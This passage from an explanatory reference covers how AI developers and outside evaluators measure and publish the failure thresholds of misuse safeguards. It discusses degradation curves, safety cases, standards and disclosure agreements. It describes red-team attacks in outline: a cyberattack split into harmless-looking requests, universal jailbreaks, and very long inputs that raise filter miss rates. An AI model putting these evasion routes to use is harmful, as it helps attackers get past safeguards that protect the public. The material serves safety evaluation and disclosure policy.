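The phrase also covers only universal jailbreaks. Testers from the firm Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible narrower breaks. In ten of these, the testers had divided a cyberattack into requests that each looked harmless. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic doesn't count these as failures of the safeguard, because it expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable 5.1's help. That may be right, but readers couldn't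 judge it if the system card didn't describe the sessions.

### From a test result to a claim about risk

None of these formats tells an operator how much protection is enough. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which summarises the UK institute's advice to developers, starts with that question. It has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must withstand, and any assumptions.
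2. List the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, with outsiders gathering or checking some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The first step, in which developers name the attackers and state what the safeguards must prevent, matters most for a failure threshold. It lets them estimate how much stress to expect and decide which failure rate is too high. They need both numbers to calculate the margin on a degradation curve, which is the gap between the expected stress and the stress at which the failure rate becomes too high.

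The fifth step produces something close to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer and colleagues, gives one for a hypothetical developer. Its main claim is that the model, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a stated limit. The developer divides this into smaller claims that tests or experts can check. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example as a way to use test results in decisions.

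The link between a test and a risk can be shown with a much simpler formula than the paper's own model:

extra harms per year = n · e · (q₁ − q₀)

The number of people who seriously attempt the harm each year is n, and e is the share of them who get past the safeguards. An attempt succeeds with probability q₁ with the model's help and q₀ without it. If n is 200, q₁ is 1%, q₀ is 0.1%, and the developer's limit is 0.1 extra harms a year, then e must stay below 0.1/(200 × (0.01 − 0.001)), or about 5.6%. The failure threshold that matters is the level of effort at which 5.6% of attackers get through.

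These numbers are invented, and a real developer would have trouble replacing them with real estimates. Tests of the safeguard measure only e. If the developer assumes 200 attackers and there are actually 2,000, the permitted share falls to 0.56%, and no amount of red-teaming would reveal the mistake. An error of that size could easily outweigh any error in the measured curve.

The argument also holds only if the hired attackers are at least as capable as the real ones and the developer notices a new jailbreak in time. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for a response but call that figure an arbitrary placeholder. A developer who copied it without checking how fast its own team works would have an untested assumption in its safety case.

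Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. Developers can argue that the model isn't capable enough to help with the harm (an inability case), or accept that it is and rely on safeguards (a control case). Only a control case needs a degradation curve, so developers will need more of these curves as fewer models qualify for an inability case.

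### What the standards ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, comes closest to requiring a margin. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must set criteria for acceptable risk and apply them with a safety margin that allows for errors in the risk assessment and for the possibility that someone gets around the safeguards. However, that margin is in risk, while the margin in this reference is a distance in stress. The Code also sets no figure for its margin, and nuclear regulators set none when they asked for "adequate" margins.

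STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) gives a report 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for partial satisfaction and 0 otherwise. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three developers' reports that predate it, partly to learn which recommendations were hard to follow. The checklist covers what a model can do, so safeguard tests would need their own criteria. The half points are still worth copying, because a developer that gives a curve without intervals has done better than one that gives a single rate.

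In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second draft of its guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), with appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. In comments submitted before that draft, CDT (2024), a civil liberties group, noted that companies often build products on another developer's model, and that the developer's safeguard results may not apply to those products. A curve alone doesn't solve this problem. CDT wanted NIST to advise developers on how to communicate the uncertainty. It also wanted red teams to include subject experts, know the common ways around safeguards, and work in realistic conditions.

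### The minimum report

A reader needs nine pieces of information to interpret a failure threshold, based on the measurement problems described in earlier sections and the gaps in these formats.

| Item | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard version | Model, filters, cut-offs, settings, test date and share of traffic covered | The result describes a system nobody is using |
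| Stress variable | The quantity raised, its unit, and anything held fixed | "Long inputs" could mean 2,000 words or 200,000 |
| Range | Lowest and highest stress tested, and the stress expected in use | Nobody can calculate the margin |
| Curve | Failure rate and interval at each level, with false alarms alongside | A cliff looks like a slope, or heavy blocking looks like robustness |
| Definition of failure | What counts as harmful, who judged it, and the judge's error rates | A change of judge looks like a change in safety |
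| Worst group | The highest failure rate in any language, subject or type of attack | An average conceals a collapse |
| Attackers | Number, skill, hours each, tools, and knowledge of the system | A weak attack looks like a strong defence |
| Censored results | Every test that ended before failure, and where it ended | "Never failed" replaces "did not fail within 40 hours" |
| Beyond the threshold | What protection remains, whether the system fails open or closed, and recovery time | A brief overload looks the same as a permanent loss |

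It is easy to misreport which version of a safeguard was tested. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic discloses that Gray Swan had labelled some earlier runs "without thinking" when a changed default setting had caused the models to use extra reasoning. In Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs after a filter blocked the newer model. In coding scenarios the share was about half. The published rate therefore describes a combination of two models. This is the right thing to test because it is what users get, but Fable 5.1 without the fallback might produce a different curve.

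A report should give the share of traffic the safeguard checks alongside the safeguard's version, because a safeguard can't stop requests it never checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in coverage that no attack success rate would have shown. If a filter misses 1% of the harmful requests it checks, and 5% of harmful requests bypass it, the overall miss rate is about 6%.

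Reports also need to give the false alarm rate next to the failure rate. The claude.ai instructions raised Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%, but also raised its rate of refusing harmless requests from 0% to 0.34%. Most people would accept that exchange, but they need both rates to judge it.

### "Blocks 99% of attacks", rewritten

Suppose a developer advertises a filter that "blocks 99% of attacks". The claim might rest on these results, which are invented for illustration:

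| Input length (words) | Missed, out of 500 | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.0% | 0.3–2.3% |
| 4,000 | 9 | 1.8% | 0.8–3.4% |
| 8,000 | 20 | 4.0% | 2.5–6.1% |
| 16,000 | 60 | 12% | 9–15% |
| 32,000 | 150 | 30% | 26–34% |

An honest version of the claim would read something like this:

> *Illustration.* In October 2026, version 4.1 of the filter, at the cut-off used on the public service, missed 1% of prewritten attacks in inputs of 1,000 words and 30% in inputs of 32,000 words. False alarms rose from 0.1% to 0.4% over the same range. Two human reviewers judged every answer, and any usable harmful detail counted as a miss. The miss rate reached 5% between 4,000 and 16,000 words. About 99% of real inputs are shorter than 2,000 words. In the worst of ten languages, the filter missed 8 of 50 attacks at 8,000 words (interval 7–29%). Four experienced red-teamers who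 knew how the filter worked each had 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak. One succeeded after 31 hours, and the other three ran out of time. With the filter defeated, the model still refused 40% of harmful requests. The developer took six days to block the jailbreak. If the filter gives no verdict within two seconds, the service blocks the input.

The intervals put the 5% threshold between 4,000 and 16,000 words. The whole interval is below 5% at 4,000 words and above it at 16,000. At 8,000 the interval includes 5%, so the filter may or may not have crossed the threshold by then. This range is one to three doublings above an expected maximum of 2,000 words. A developer could narrow it by running more tests at around 8,000 words.

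This is too long for an advertisement. A one-sentence version could be "blocks 99% of prewritten attacks in short inputs and 70% in very long ones; one of four experts broke it within 40 hours". A customer with long documents would still know from this to ask for the full report.

### Would publishing thresholds help attackers?

An attacker who reads that a filter misses 30% of attacks in very long inputs will probably start with long inputs. How much the report helps them depends on what they could have learned anyway. Anyone with a script and a few dollars can measure how often repeated attempts succeed, so keeping those results secret protects little. But naming the group where the filter does worst, such as one language among a hundred, could save an attacker a lot of searching.

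Developers can give regulators and outside evaluators the full results immediately, then repair the weakness before publishing. As Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI wants its assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish their findings. Software security researchers often give a company 90 days. Without a deadline, a developer who can't repair a weakness would have a permanent reason to hide it. In the meantime, the public report can give the worst group's failure rate without naming the group, or a range such as "5 to 20 expert hours". The report never has to include the attack method.

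Delay makes less sense for open-weight models. Measuring and disclosing how easily someone can remove their safeguards is most useful before release, when the developer can still decide not to release the model.

A published threshold can also become a target. If a regulator required miss rates below 1% up to 16,000 words, a developer might train the filter on inputs of exactly that length and leave a cliff at 17,000. The UK institute's early approach was to keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publish only selected results, as the trade association techUK explained in 2024. Keeping everything secret, however, would make the results impossible to check. A better compromise is to publish the kind of stress and the definition of failure but let an outside tester choose the exact levels and prompts, including some well past the required range.

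Developers can also meet a target by redefining it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for help with novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. That threshold concerns a model's abilities rather than its safeguards, and there may be good reasons for the change. A developer who redefines a failure threshold should report results under both definitions at least once, so that readers can tell whether the safeguard improved or the standard became easier.

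A threshold can be out of date within weeks. A model update can ruin a probe, as Duan found, and a new attack can do the same without any update. In October 2024, AISI listed newly discovered ways to get around safeguards among its reasons for retesting a model. After each update, a script can rerun only the levels around the old threshold, which in the illustration would be 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 words. Expert testing is too slow and expensive to repeat that often, so the report should state which version the experts attacked and mark the result as carried over.

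Developers change their tests as well as their safeguards. Anthropic warns that its figures for older models differ from those in earlier system cards because it has updated its evaluations. When it revised one automated test of its cyber safeguards, it reran the test on four models, eight times each. Readers can compare those four results with one another, but not with results from before the revision.

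### Who may publish

Developers decide most of what the public learns about their safeguards, and outside evaluators usually work under contracts that limit what they can publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic can redact but can't veto. The company argues that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

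METR's first reports under this arrangement show how the terms work in practice, though they contain no degradation curves because they concern how much AI speeds up AI research. METR published the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

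The terms leave room for disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but also wrote that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the conditions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has editorial control, takes no payment, and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models used only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

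Another assessor, Apollo Research, accepted similar limits. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

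Critics think OpenAI's programme is too restrictive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what the company promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-level access.

The right to say "redactions affected our conclusions" is useful but insufficient for reporting a failure threshold. Readers learn that something is missing, but not whether the safeguard fails after one hour or a hundred. Evaluators and developers could avoid much of this problem by agreeing before the test on a few items that nobody may redact and that don't reveal how an attack works, such as the stress variable, the range tested, the number of attackers and where each censored test ended.

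More of these contracts are likely because, according to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. If an auditor measures a full degradation curve but is allowed to publish only a verdict, the public would learn even less than it does from the single rate that developers report now.
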